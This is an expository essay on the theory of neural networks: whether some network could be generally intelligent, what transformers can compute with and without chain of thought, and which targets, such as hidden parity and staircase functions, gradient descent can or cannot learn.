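1. Everything a person does over a lifetime, in response to everything that reaches their senses, is a computation of bounded size.
2. A large enough network can simulate any computation of bounded size.
3. So some setting of some network's parameters reproduces that person's behaviour. By any definition that takes people as the standard, that setting is generally intelligent.

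"Reproduces" here means that the network behaves in a way the person might have behaved. Brains are noisy, and tiny differences can grow into large ones, so no simulation would repeat one person's actual life.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected the claim that behaviour is a computation, and the physicist Roger Penrose has developed the objection since 1989. They start from Gödel's theorem, which implies that for any consistent set of mathematical rules that a machine can follow and that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be equivalent to any such set of rules. Penrose concludes that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he looks for them in quantum physics.

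The usual reply is that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent. People often cannot tell whether a complicated set of rules is consistent, especially one that describes their own reasoning, and human reasoning may well contain contradictions. A mathematician can prove that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, but a machine that follows the rules can prove that too.

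Another reply to Penrose does not depend on Gödel. Only a problem with infinitely many cases can be uncomputable. A person lives for a limited time, and noise limits the precision of the senses, so there are finitely many distinguishable histories of what they could see, hear and feel. A table of responses to all of them exists, even if Penrose is right about physics. His theory would still matter for the size of the network, because if the brain relied on a process that computers can't imitate efficiently, the smallest adequate network might be impossibly large.

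**Embodiment.** Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that intelligence belongs to a whole body acting in the world, so simulating a brain alone would leave out something essential. The argument from brain simulation can accommodate much of this. The simulation can include hormones and reflexes, and the network can receive signals from cameras and control motors. But a network that only reads and writes text can't reproduce everything a person does, so the argument does not cover text-only language models. Embodiment may also matter more for acquiring intelligence than for having it. If so, it is an objection to how developers train networks, not to the existence of a suitable setting of their parameters.

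A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs one update per millisecond, about the length of a nerve impulse, then 80 years of brain activity takes 2.5 × 10²⁶ updates. The general T² bound on network size is the square of that number, 6 × 10⁵², which is several hundred times the number of atoms in the Earth.

But a brain is already a network of simple units, so a neural network can copy its structure directly instead of treating it as an arbitrary program. The copy needs one layer for each millisecond of brain activity, and each layer needs about as many connections as the brain has synapses. The same rules apply at every millisecond, so a recurrent network can reuse one layer's parameters. On these assumptions, the recurrent network needs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ parameters, about 60 to 600 times as many as DeepSeek's largest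 V4 model.

The true figure could be higher if describing a synapse or nerve cell takes more than a few numbers. It could also be lower, because a network could behave intelligently without working the way the brain does. Nobody knows the smallest size that would suffice.

The argument concerns a network with fixed weights, but such a network can still simulate a brain's synapses as they change throughout life. Fixed weights can update a changing state, as when a language model learns a game within a chat. A recurrent network can therefore keep the simulated synapses in its state and the rules for updating them in its weights. A changing synapse multiplies a signal by a stored number, and a network with fixed weights can do this with Yarotsky's multiplier.

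The existence argument requires a very large state that lasts a lifetime, which a language model that starts each session with an empty context does not have. The argument therefore supports networks that run in a loop and keep their state, or an enormous network with a separate layer for every millisecond, but not a network that keeps no state between one input and the next.

### What existence alone is worth

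If the argument is sound, nobody can dismiss deep learning on the grounds that no neural network could be generally intelligent. But the argument gives deep learning no advantage over other methods, because logic circuits, lookup tables and ordinary computer programs can also reproduce a bounded computation. It also doesn't show how to find the right network or program, and few people expect a programmer to write general intelligence by hand.

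Estimating how large a network must be is more useful than knowing only that one exists. Engineers could conceivably build a network with 10¹⁵ parameters, but not a conversation table like Block's. But Danhofer and colleagues point out that learning a function from examples may be computationally infeasible even when a deep network can represent it efficiently. Evolution produced brains, but through a different kind of search from gradient descent.

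## What transformers can compute, with and without intermediate steps

A network that simulates a brain has to take many steps in sequence, but a single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. This may limit what the transformer can compute in one pass when each step needs the result of the step before. It doesn't prevent the transformer from finding out whether a list of a million digits contains a 7, since a million workers could each check one digit at the same time.

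### Circuits

Theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output, so it counts the steps that must happen in sequence. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a separate circuit for every input length n. The number of gates may grow with n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Four classes of problems matter here:

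- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Circuits with these gates can count.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each gate has at most two inputs.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

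Each class contains the ones before it. In 1984 Furst, Saxe and Sipser published a proof that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. These circuits cannot compute majority either, so TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰. Nobody has proved that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that TC⁰ could even equal P. Most theorists expect TC⁰ and P to differ, because otherwise a fixed number of parallel steps could replace any efficient computation, however long.

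### Limits with and without a chain of thought

The attention in the proofs is often simpler than in real models. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Averaging hard attention divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score, and unique hard attention picks a single position. Precision, the number of bits in each number that the transformer computes, also matters. The main results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect are:

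| Chain of thought | Attention | Precision | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax or averaging hard | Constant | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| None | Softmax or averaging hard | Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Polynomially long | Averaging hard | Proportional to log n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Averaging hard | Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can |
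| Unlimited | Softmax | Proportional to log n | Whatever a Turing machine can |

For the first two rows, theorists translate the transformer into a circuit. Each arithmetic operation becomes a small group of gates, and the circuit's depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed. Averaging n numbers involves counting, which takes majority gates. But if each number is stored in a constant number of bits, an attention weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough. The transformer then can't average evenly over a long text, and AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to simulate it.

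A polynomially long chain can record every step of a polynomial-time computation. Conversely, an ordinary computer can work out each token of such a chain, and therefore the whole chain, in polynomial time. Chains of only about log n tokens are much weaker, keeping a softmax transformer within AC⁰ at constant precision and TC⁰ at logarithmic precision.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and somebody swaps two of them at a time. Swapping positions 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE, and then swapping positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to determine the final arrangement. The word problem of S₅ is the task of working out the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, where S₅ is the set of all 120 rearrangements.

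The obvious method takes n steps in sequence for n swaps. A faster one combines neighbouring swaps in parallel. Each pair of swaps becomes a single rearrangement, then each pair of rearrangements is combined in the same way, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. But every doubling of n adds a round, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. A layer could combine more swaps at once, but the table it would need grows quickly. With ten possible swaps, a table covering every sequence of eight has 100 million rows.

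Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can solve the problem for four cups. For five, David Barrington showed in the 1980s that the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so solving it with such circuits would make TC⁰ equal to NC¹. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, and therefore that a single pass with logarithmic precision fails once n is large enough.

With constant precision, the failure is certain. A string of bits can be encoded as a sequence of swaps, where each 1 swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, and each 0 swaps those in positions 4 and 5. The first two cups end up exchanged exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Anything that tracks the cups can therefore compute parity, which AC⁰ circuits cannot do.

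A chain of thought makes the task easy. The model writes down the arrangement after each swap, so each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. With 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, there are 1,200 combinations, few enough for a small network to store. More swaps make the text longer without making any single step harder.

### More layers instead of more text

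The pairing method suggests that a transformer needs about log n layers to track the cups without writing anything. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that this is enough for the cups and for every other task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do while reading its input once. For the cups, the states are the 120 arrangements. Their construction runs a block of eight layers about log₂ n times, then nine final layers. The proof assumes averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision and a slightly modified form of normalisation.

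If the layers don't have to share their parameters, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 of them are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers, such as OLMo 7B, could then handle about 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers about 262,000. (The published figures of 107 and 440,000 leave out the rounding.)

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on a version of the cup problem that allows only the 60 rearrangements an even number of swaps can produce. They measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. On the line they fitted to their best models, 6 layers are enough for about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 310. Widening the network helped much less. With 6 layers, doubling the number of values that represent each token added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need more than 10¹⁴ values per token to match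 the 24-layer one.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of n points. The transformer first finds which pairs of points are at most one link apart, then two, four, eight and so on, using 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Eighty layers are therefore enough for 2.1 billion points, a limit they call practically unbounded. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which limits n long before the number of layers does. It needs about two million blank tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

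Logarithmic depth probably isn't enough to solve every problem in P. Theorists expect that some of these problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, need many more sequential steps.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head. The rule for that symbol and the machine's current state determines what to write, where to move the head, and which state comes next.

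A transformer can simulate the machine by writing one token per step, which records the new state, the symbol it wrote and the move. It never copies out the tape, so it has to work out from this log which symbol is under the head:

1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the position of the head.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head stood on the same cell.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

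Suppose the log so far is:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X | Right |
| 2 | 1 | Y | Right |
| 3 | 2 | Z | Left |

The head is now on cell 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It last visited that cell at step 2, when the machine wrote Y, so it now reads Y. If the head had never visited the cell, the symbol would come from the original input or be blank. The ReLU network in the transformer then looks up the rule, and the model writes the next token.

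This explains two of the assumptions in the table. Attention computes averages, so the transformer represents the head position as the average of the moves so far. After a million steps, the averages for neighbouring positions differ by a millionth, and telling them apart takes about 20 bits. The second and third steps also require attention to pick out one entry in the log, which is difficult with softmax when the text is long. If the right entry scores 1 point higher than a million others, it gets less than 0.0003% of the weight. To get 99%, it needs a lead of about 18 points, and that lead has to grow with the length of the log.

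### Closer to real transformers

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer to simulate a counter machine. A counter machine has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Each token names an operation, and attention counts how often each operation has occurred instead of looking up a single entry. To check whether a string contains an even number of a's, for example, the model keeps writing a token that means "subtract two". If there are six a's, the count reaches zero after three such tokens, and the model accepts.

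The proof multiplies attention scores by log n and uses a step function alongside ReLU. For arbitrary inputs, it also adds a term to the scores that depends on the positions of the two tokens. Without that term, the counting method can't recognise palindromes. The method is also extremely slow. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) reports that the chain grows exponentially with the running time of the Turing machine. If each extra step only doubled the chain, a 100-step computation would take about 10³⁰ tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein also give the precision as proportional to the running time, whereas Kolaitis and Sengupta call it logarithmic. Both can be right, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing chain length is proportional to the running time.

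Brösamle and Eckstein use softmax attention and low-precision numbers, and the chain of thought needs only a fixed number of tokens per Turing-machine step, but the transformer's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest running time it has to handle. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

They also analyse summarised chains of thought, in which the model writes a stretch of text, ends it with a summary and continues from the summary alone. The context then has to hold only the machine's current memory, not its whole history. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic search. With summaries, the models solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text became too long. Larger models handled longer texts, but switching from 16-bit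 to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. These results fit their theory better than earlier ones in which precision was the limiting resource.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) that no single transformer with fixed precision is Turing-complete, even with a chain of thought. As the input grows, its position encodings start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. With unlimited precision, changing one token of an n-token input changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This effect shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the model's confidence in answers that depend on one token falls.

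This bound is consistent with the proof by Jiang and colleagues because it applies to transformers whose attention scores stay within a fixed range, while their transformers multiply the scores by log n.

Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent can be Turing-complete by running fixed-precision transformers in a loop, with an external memory and simple tools to read and write it. This is not very surprising, because a Turing machine is a finite table of rules attached to an unlimited tape, and the agent uses the transformers as the table and the memory as the tape.

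In one experiment, language models evaluated arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations, either in a single response or as part of an agent. In the single response, the model could reason in text. The agent called the model repeatedly, choosing and computing one operation at a time and storing the shortened expression. At 30 operations, the agent was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model. On short expressions it was sometimes less accurate, because each extra call to the model was another chance to make a mistake.

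**Loops.** A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it writes each token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) proves that L loops per token can reduce both the number of generated tokens and the necessary context by a factor of L, compared with the same simulation without loops. With 100 loops, a chain of a million tokens would shrink to about 10,000. The learned parameters don't grow with the input, but the position codes and the context must suit the amount of memory the computation needs. The proof assumes that the model starts with the right intermediate results stored, and it doesn't count the computation needed to produce them. If real models can work this way, the length of their visible text is a poor measure of how many steps they take.

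Transformers are much weaker under other assumptions. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies Vaswani and colleagues' original architecture with rounded numbers and no information about token positions. Whether such a transformer accepts an input depends only on how often each token occurs, and it can't tell counts apart above some limit. It can check whether an input has exactly five a's, but it can't check whether inputs of any length have more a's than b's. If it never stops writing, its output eventually repeats a cycle in which no token occurs twice.

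### How long a chain has to be

Long chains of thought take a lot of computation, so it is useful to know how short they can be. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that when a transformer has unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers, the chain it needs to compute parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

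The proof fixes the values of some input bits so that the attention heads keep attending to those bits. Each number inside the transformer then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain of intermediate steps is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits for each token determines the whole chain, including the answer, while some bits are still free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for one of that bit's two values.

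The same bound applies to every task outside AC⁰ that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the cups. Writing the arrangement after every swap is therefore close to the best possible, because a model could skip some lines but not nearly all of them. Transformers that Amiri and colleagues trained on parity still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third intermediate result, but failed when they left out many more.

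The proof doesn't cover softmax or averaging attention, which can count the 1s in a single layer. Some softmax constructions compute parity without a chain, though Amiri and colleagues note that trained transformers consistently struggle to do so on long inputs. The bound also doesn't apply if the number of layers grows with the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that grows this way can track the cups without a chain.

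### From the theorems to deployed models

Strictly speaking, no deployed model or laptop is Turing-complete, because both have limited memory. A model with a fixed size and a maximum context has finitely many possible inputs, so a fixed-depth circuit could in principle store all the answers in a table. Complexity classes describe what can be computed as inputs grow without limit. For a particular model, an explicit formula such as 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 is more informative than the name of a class.

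The limits also concern the worst case. A transformer that cannot solve a problem in general must fail on some long inputs, but it might succeed on nearly all the inputs people give it. For example, in a network where most points are only a few links apart, a short search finds most routes.

The negative results also apply to trained models that meet their assumptions. The positive results are harder to apply to trained models, because theorists choose the weights by hand and training may never find them. These positive results also assume that the model writes every token correctly. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and nothing corrects the mistakes, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right only about 37% of the time.

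So the TC⁰ limit on a single pass is weak evidence against general intelligence in language models, which usually write intermediate text before they answer. To follow a thousand swaps, people also need to keep track as they go. But Turing completeness is equally weak evidence in favour, since very simple machines are also Turing complete.

The amount of changing state a model can keep may be a more serious limit. Even with a chain of thought, a transformer's only lasting state is the text, because it could recompute everything else from that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a context of a million tokens holds about two megabytes. Simulating a brain with one byte for each of its 10¹⁴ synapses would take 50 million times as much. An agent with external storage could hold that much, and general intelligence may need far less.

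## What gradient descent can and cannot find

Theorists can choose a network's weights by hand, but training has to find them by following the slope of the loss. In the worst case, finding good weights this way is probably infeasible, even for a tiny network.

In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training a three-unit network is NP-complete. Two hidden units read the inputs, and a third unit combines their outputs. Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The task is to decide whether any weights fit a given list of labeled examples exactly. A fast method that worked on every list would also solve thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021)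 adds that finding the weights stays NP-hard even if a network of the same size produced the labels, which guarantees that a perfect fit exists.

Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters to a low loss. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers the most awkward lists of examples and allows only two hidden units. Real data may be easier, and a developer whose network can't fit the data can use a larger one. (The same gap between worst cases and ordinary ones matters for the claim that learning human-like behaviour is itself NP-hard.)

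### Why large networks reach low loss

Gradient descent can get stuck in small networks, such as the nine-parameter network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the constants in its hidden units start just below zero and its input weights are random, each hidden unit has about a one-in-four chance that both its input weights are negative and it therefore outputs 0 for all four inputs. If both units start like this, small changes to their weights have no effect, so the slopes are zero. Only the final constant can still change, and it settles at ½, which leaves a total squared error of 1. This happens to about one in 16 networks with two hidden units, but only to about one in a trillion with 20.

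A point where all slopes are zero can be a local minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, or a saddle point, where it curves downwards in at least one direction and training can continue. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a network with nine parameters would have one minimum for every 512 such points, and a network with a thousand would have about one in 10³⁰¹. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that the zero-slope points reached in training large networks are therefore mostly saddles. The independence assumption comes from the study of random surfaces, and nobody has proved it for real networks.

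Proofs show that gradient descent with small steps from a random start almost never ends at a saddle point where the loss curves downward in some direction, but it can take exponentially long to escape one. In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved that bad local minima also exist for networks with 6 to 20 ReLU units, with data produced by a network of the same size. In their experiments, adding a few units made such minima much rarer.

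The strongest proofs concern over-parameterised networks, which have far more parameters than training examples. If the network is wide enough, tiny changes to many weights can fit the data, and over such small changes the output is almost a linear function of the weights (the neural tangent kernel regime). Gradient descent then reaches zero training loss, even on random labels. But the proofs typically require much wider networks than developers use.

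Low-loss settings also seem to be connected. In 2018 two research groups found that they could usually join two separately trained networks by a curved path through parameter space along which the loss stayed low. Mathematicians have proved this for networks with extremely wide layers or under other special conditions. But this connectedness is only useful if training reaches a low-loss setting, and for some targets the gradient doesn't lead to one.

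### Parity, a target with no partial credit

The hidden parity problem can be pictured as a panel of 50 switches and a lamp. Some of the switches are wired to the lamp, which lights up when an odd number of those switches are on. A learner isn't told which switches are wired. It sees random switch settings, each with the state of the lamp, and has to predict whether the lamp will be on for new settings.

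A small network can represent the answer. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows that one hidden layer of 3n/2 ReLU units is enough for n switches, so 50 switches need only 75 units.

Finding the wired switches is also easy with the right method. Write s₁ = 1 if switch 1 is wired and 0 if not, and so on. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three switches, the examples might be:

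| Switches on | Lamp | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | On | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 2 and 3 | On | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Off | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Substituting the first equation into the third gives 1 + s₃ = 0, so s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the usual school method for simultaneous equations. For 50 switches, 60 random examples are sufficient more than 99.9% of the time, and a laptop can solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

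Gradient training fails on the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with 10n hidden ReLU units, more than enough to represent any answer. Accuracy fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

To see why, write each switch as +1 or −1 and the lamp as +1 or −1. Each possible target h is then the product of the wired switches, and there are 2ⁿ possible targets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure how much the gradient at a given parameter setting varies from one target to another. For squared error the argument has four steps:

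1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero. The 2ⁿ targets are completely uncorrelated with each other.
2. If the network outputs f(x) and the loss is ½(f(x) − h(x))², the slope for weight j is the average of (f(x) − h(x))gⱼ(x), where gⱼ(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The part with f is the same for every target. The target only affects the average of h(x)gⱼ(x), which is the correlation between h and gⱼ.
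3. No function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all 2ⁿ parities add up to no more than the average of gⱼ². The typical squared correlation is therefore at most that average divided by 2ⁿ.
4. Adding this up over all the weights gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where G² is an upper limit on the average of g₁² + g₂² + … over the inputs.

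For n = 50, 2ⁿ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so the variance is at most 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ G² and its square root is at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ G. If the slopes of the network's output have a typical total size of 1, the part of the gradient that depends on the wiring has a typical size of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have rounding errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of their own size. Sampling noise is a bigger problem. Averaging over m examples reduces it roughly in proportion to 1/√m, so it would take about 10¹⁵ examples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

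The bound holds for any architecture and any parameter setting. A larger network could help only by raising G, which would have to grow exponentially with n. Since the gradient is almost the same for every target, training follows almost the same path whichever switches are wired, so it can't reach different answers for different targets.

To turn that last step into a proof, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make an extra assumption, that the learner receives each gradient with a small error that could take any form. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the conclusion doesn't follow without some such assumption, because a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual random inputs. A single example's gradient reveals f(x) because it contains the factor f(x) − h(x), and this information is hidden only when gradients are averaged over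 many examples.

The difficulty of learning parity also depends on the relevant subset of inputs being unknown. Networks can learn the parity of all the inputs if the architecture suits the task, as some recurrent networks do. Shamir proved a similar bound for another kind of target, which applies a periodic function, such as a rapid sine wave, to an unknown weighted sum of the inputs.

### Statistical queries and ciphers

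Michael Kearns's statistical query model, from the 1990s, describes learners that never see an individual example. They can query only averages, such as how often switch 3 and the lamp agree, and each answer has a small error. If the lamp is controlled by a hidden parity of two or more switches, every switch agrees with it 50% of the time. Any other query also has nearly the same answer for nearly all possible wirings, so a learner needs exponentially many queries.

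A gradient over a large batch is a list of averages, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients is a statistical-query method and has the same limits. Gaussian elimination avoids those limits because it uses each example exactly, but this also means that errors in the examples can break it. If a constant fraction of the lamp readings are wrong, nobody knows any efficient method for solving the problem, and *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that theorists believe none exists.

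As long as secure ciphers exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small network can represent. A good cipher with a secret key turns inputs into outputs that look random to anyone without the key. A small network can compute such a cipher because a small circuit can. But an efficient algorithm that learned from examples to predict the outputs for new inputs would break the cipher.

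This applies equally to evolution, to people and to any future learning algorithm, so it is not a reason to prefer another approach over deep learning. Parity is a failure more specific to gradient descent, because another algorithm solves it easily.

### When gradient descent can imitate any learner

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that SGD can train some network of polynomial size to learn any class of functions that some algorithm can learn from examples in polynomial time. This seems to contradict the parity results. The network's architecture and initial weights depend on the algorithm but not on the function to be learned. The result holds even with a small amount of noise in the gradients.

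The trick is to build a computer into the initial weights. Part of the network carries out the learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, and other weights serve as its memory. SGD on one example at a time changes the memory weights to record the data, and the rest of the network computes with what they store.

The construction requires access to individual examples. Abbe and Sandon prove that with large enough batches and some noise, gradient descent fails on hidden parities from every initialisation. With polynomial resources, it can then learn products of k unknown inputs only if k stays fixed as the total number of inputs grows.

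Abbe, Kamath and colleagues showed that what SGD can learn depends on both batch size and rounding. Suppose training rounds each slope to a multiple of ρ and averages over b examples. If bρ is less than 1/8, SGD can still imitate any learner that uses examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a learner limited to statistical queries. If ρ = 1/256, imitation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples and is impossible for batches far larger than about 65,000 times log n. Nobody has settled what happens for batch sizes in between.

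Neither theorem describes how people usually train networks. Developers start from random weights that don't favour any particular input, and they draw the weights in different parts of a layer from the same distribution. In the imitation constructions, a designer builds the learning algorithm into the network before training, and a designer who knew that Gaussian elimination was the right algorithm could run it directly. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use SGD this way. But their theorem means that nobody can prove a general limit on "networks trained with SGD" without making assumptions about the starting point, the batches or the precision.

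Pretraining gives a language model a non-random starting point for further training, and it might teach the model something like a general learning procedure. The universality theorem shows that such starting points exist, but not that pretraining leads to one.

### Staircases

Since random starting points can't find a long hidden product, it matters which targets they can find. Compare the product x₁x₂x₃ with the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each input is +1 or −1. The table gives the average of each target multiplied by a feature the network might try:

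| Feature | Target x₁x₂x₃ | Target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 |

A network trained on the product can't lower its loss until it combines all three inputs, whereas one trained on the sum can lower it using x₁ alone. Once some hidden units represent x₁, the network only needs to add one input to get x₁x₂, and then another to get x₁x₂x₃. There are 4,060 possible triples among 30 inputs, but a learner that adds one input at a time has at most 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 candidates to try. For products of ten of the 30 inputs, there are about 30 million combinations but at most 255 candidates.

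Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The staircase property*, using 30 inputs and terms that multiply up to ten of them. They trained the same network, with five layers of 40 units each, once on the ten-input product alone and once on the ten-term staircase that ends with that product. The network made no progress on the product alone, but it learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length. So it learned the ten-input product when the shorter terms led up to it.

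They also proved that networks can learn any function with this structure in polynomial time. The proof uses an unusual training method that adjusts one unit at a time, layer by layer, in a network whose units square their inputs. But they conjectured that ordinary networks can't learn a staircase whose lower steps are missing, even when the longest term is the product of all the inputs. A statistical-query algorithm could start from that known term and work downwards by removing one input at a time, while gradient descent has to start from the bottom.

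Later work made the requirement more exact. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one input that no earlier term contains. For a standard mathematical idealisation of two-layer networks, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves that SGD can learn a function of a few inputs from a number of examples proportional to d, the total number of inputs, only if the function has this property. With rare exceptions, the property is also sufficient. The constant in this guarantee grows so fast with the number of relevant inputs that the theorem shows how the number of examples scales with d but doesn't give a practical estimate of that number.

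The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, with the terms in the best possible order. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that the training time for a function of a few relevant inputs grows like d to the power of the leap, or d² if the leap is less than 2. With constants and logarithms left out, the conjecture gives these times for d = 1,000:

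| Target | Leap | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁹ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 5 | 10¹⁵ |

They proved a version of the conjecture for some functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. In their analysis, training moves from saddle to saddle. The loss stays nearly flat until the network starts to learn the next group of inputs, and then it falls. Saddle points therefore don't stop training, but a large leap can delay it for a very long time.

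Boaz Barak and colleagues saw similar plateaus in 2022 when they trained many kinds of network on sparse parities, in which only k of the n inputs matter. For small k, the networks learned the parities in a number of steps that grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, close to the limit for statistical-query methods. The loss did not improve for most of the training and then dropped suddenly. The weights on the relevant inputs were slowly growing during the plateau, so the networks were not searching at random.

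Staircases can also build new terms from several earlier ones. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) studies these hierarchical staircase functions. For example, multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃x₄ gives a term of four inputs in one step. If each step doubles the length of the terms, ten steps lead from single inputs to a product of 1,024 inputs.

### Supplying the missing steps

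Someone who knows how to break a problem into steps can add those steps to the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated this with images. Each example was a sequence of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the system had to determine whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. One network scored each image, and a second combined the scores. They report that when they trained the system on the final answer alone, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three. When they also trained it on the correct slope for each image, it learned quickly, even for longer sequences.

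An earlier study had found a similar failure and attributed it to local minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead measured the gradients at the start of training. With three or more images, noise almost completely obscured the part of the gradient that carried information about the slopes.

For hidden parity, the helpful steps are running parities. If ten of the 50 switches are wired, there are about 10 billion possible sets of ten. But suppose the training text first gives the parity of two wired switches, then adds a third, and so on. The first line then depends on one of 1,225 possible pairs, and each later line depends only on the previous result and one more switch.

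Noam Wies and colleagues proved in 2022 that recurrent networks can learn hidden parity efficiently when their training data includes the intermediate steps, and extended the result to other tasks that split into a manageable number of simple parts. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a similar result for transformers learning parity in 2024. Eran Malach showed the same year that even a linear next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if its training text spells out every step of the computation. Since a linear predictor is about the simplest model there is, nearly all the power in his result comes from the data.

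These results are consistent with the hardness of parity, because the steps reveal which switches are wired. Only someone who already knows that can write them. In the experiments in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, transformers learned even when the solutions combined the switches in varying orders, and the data and training time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of wired switches.

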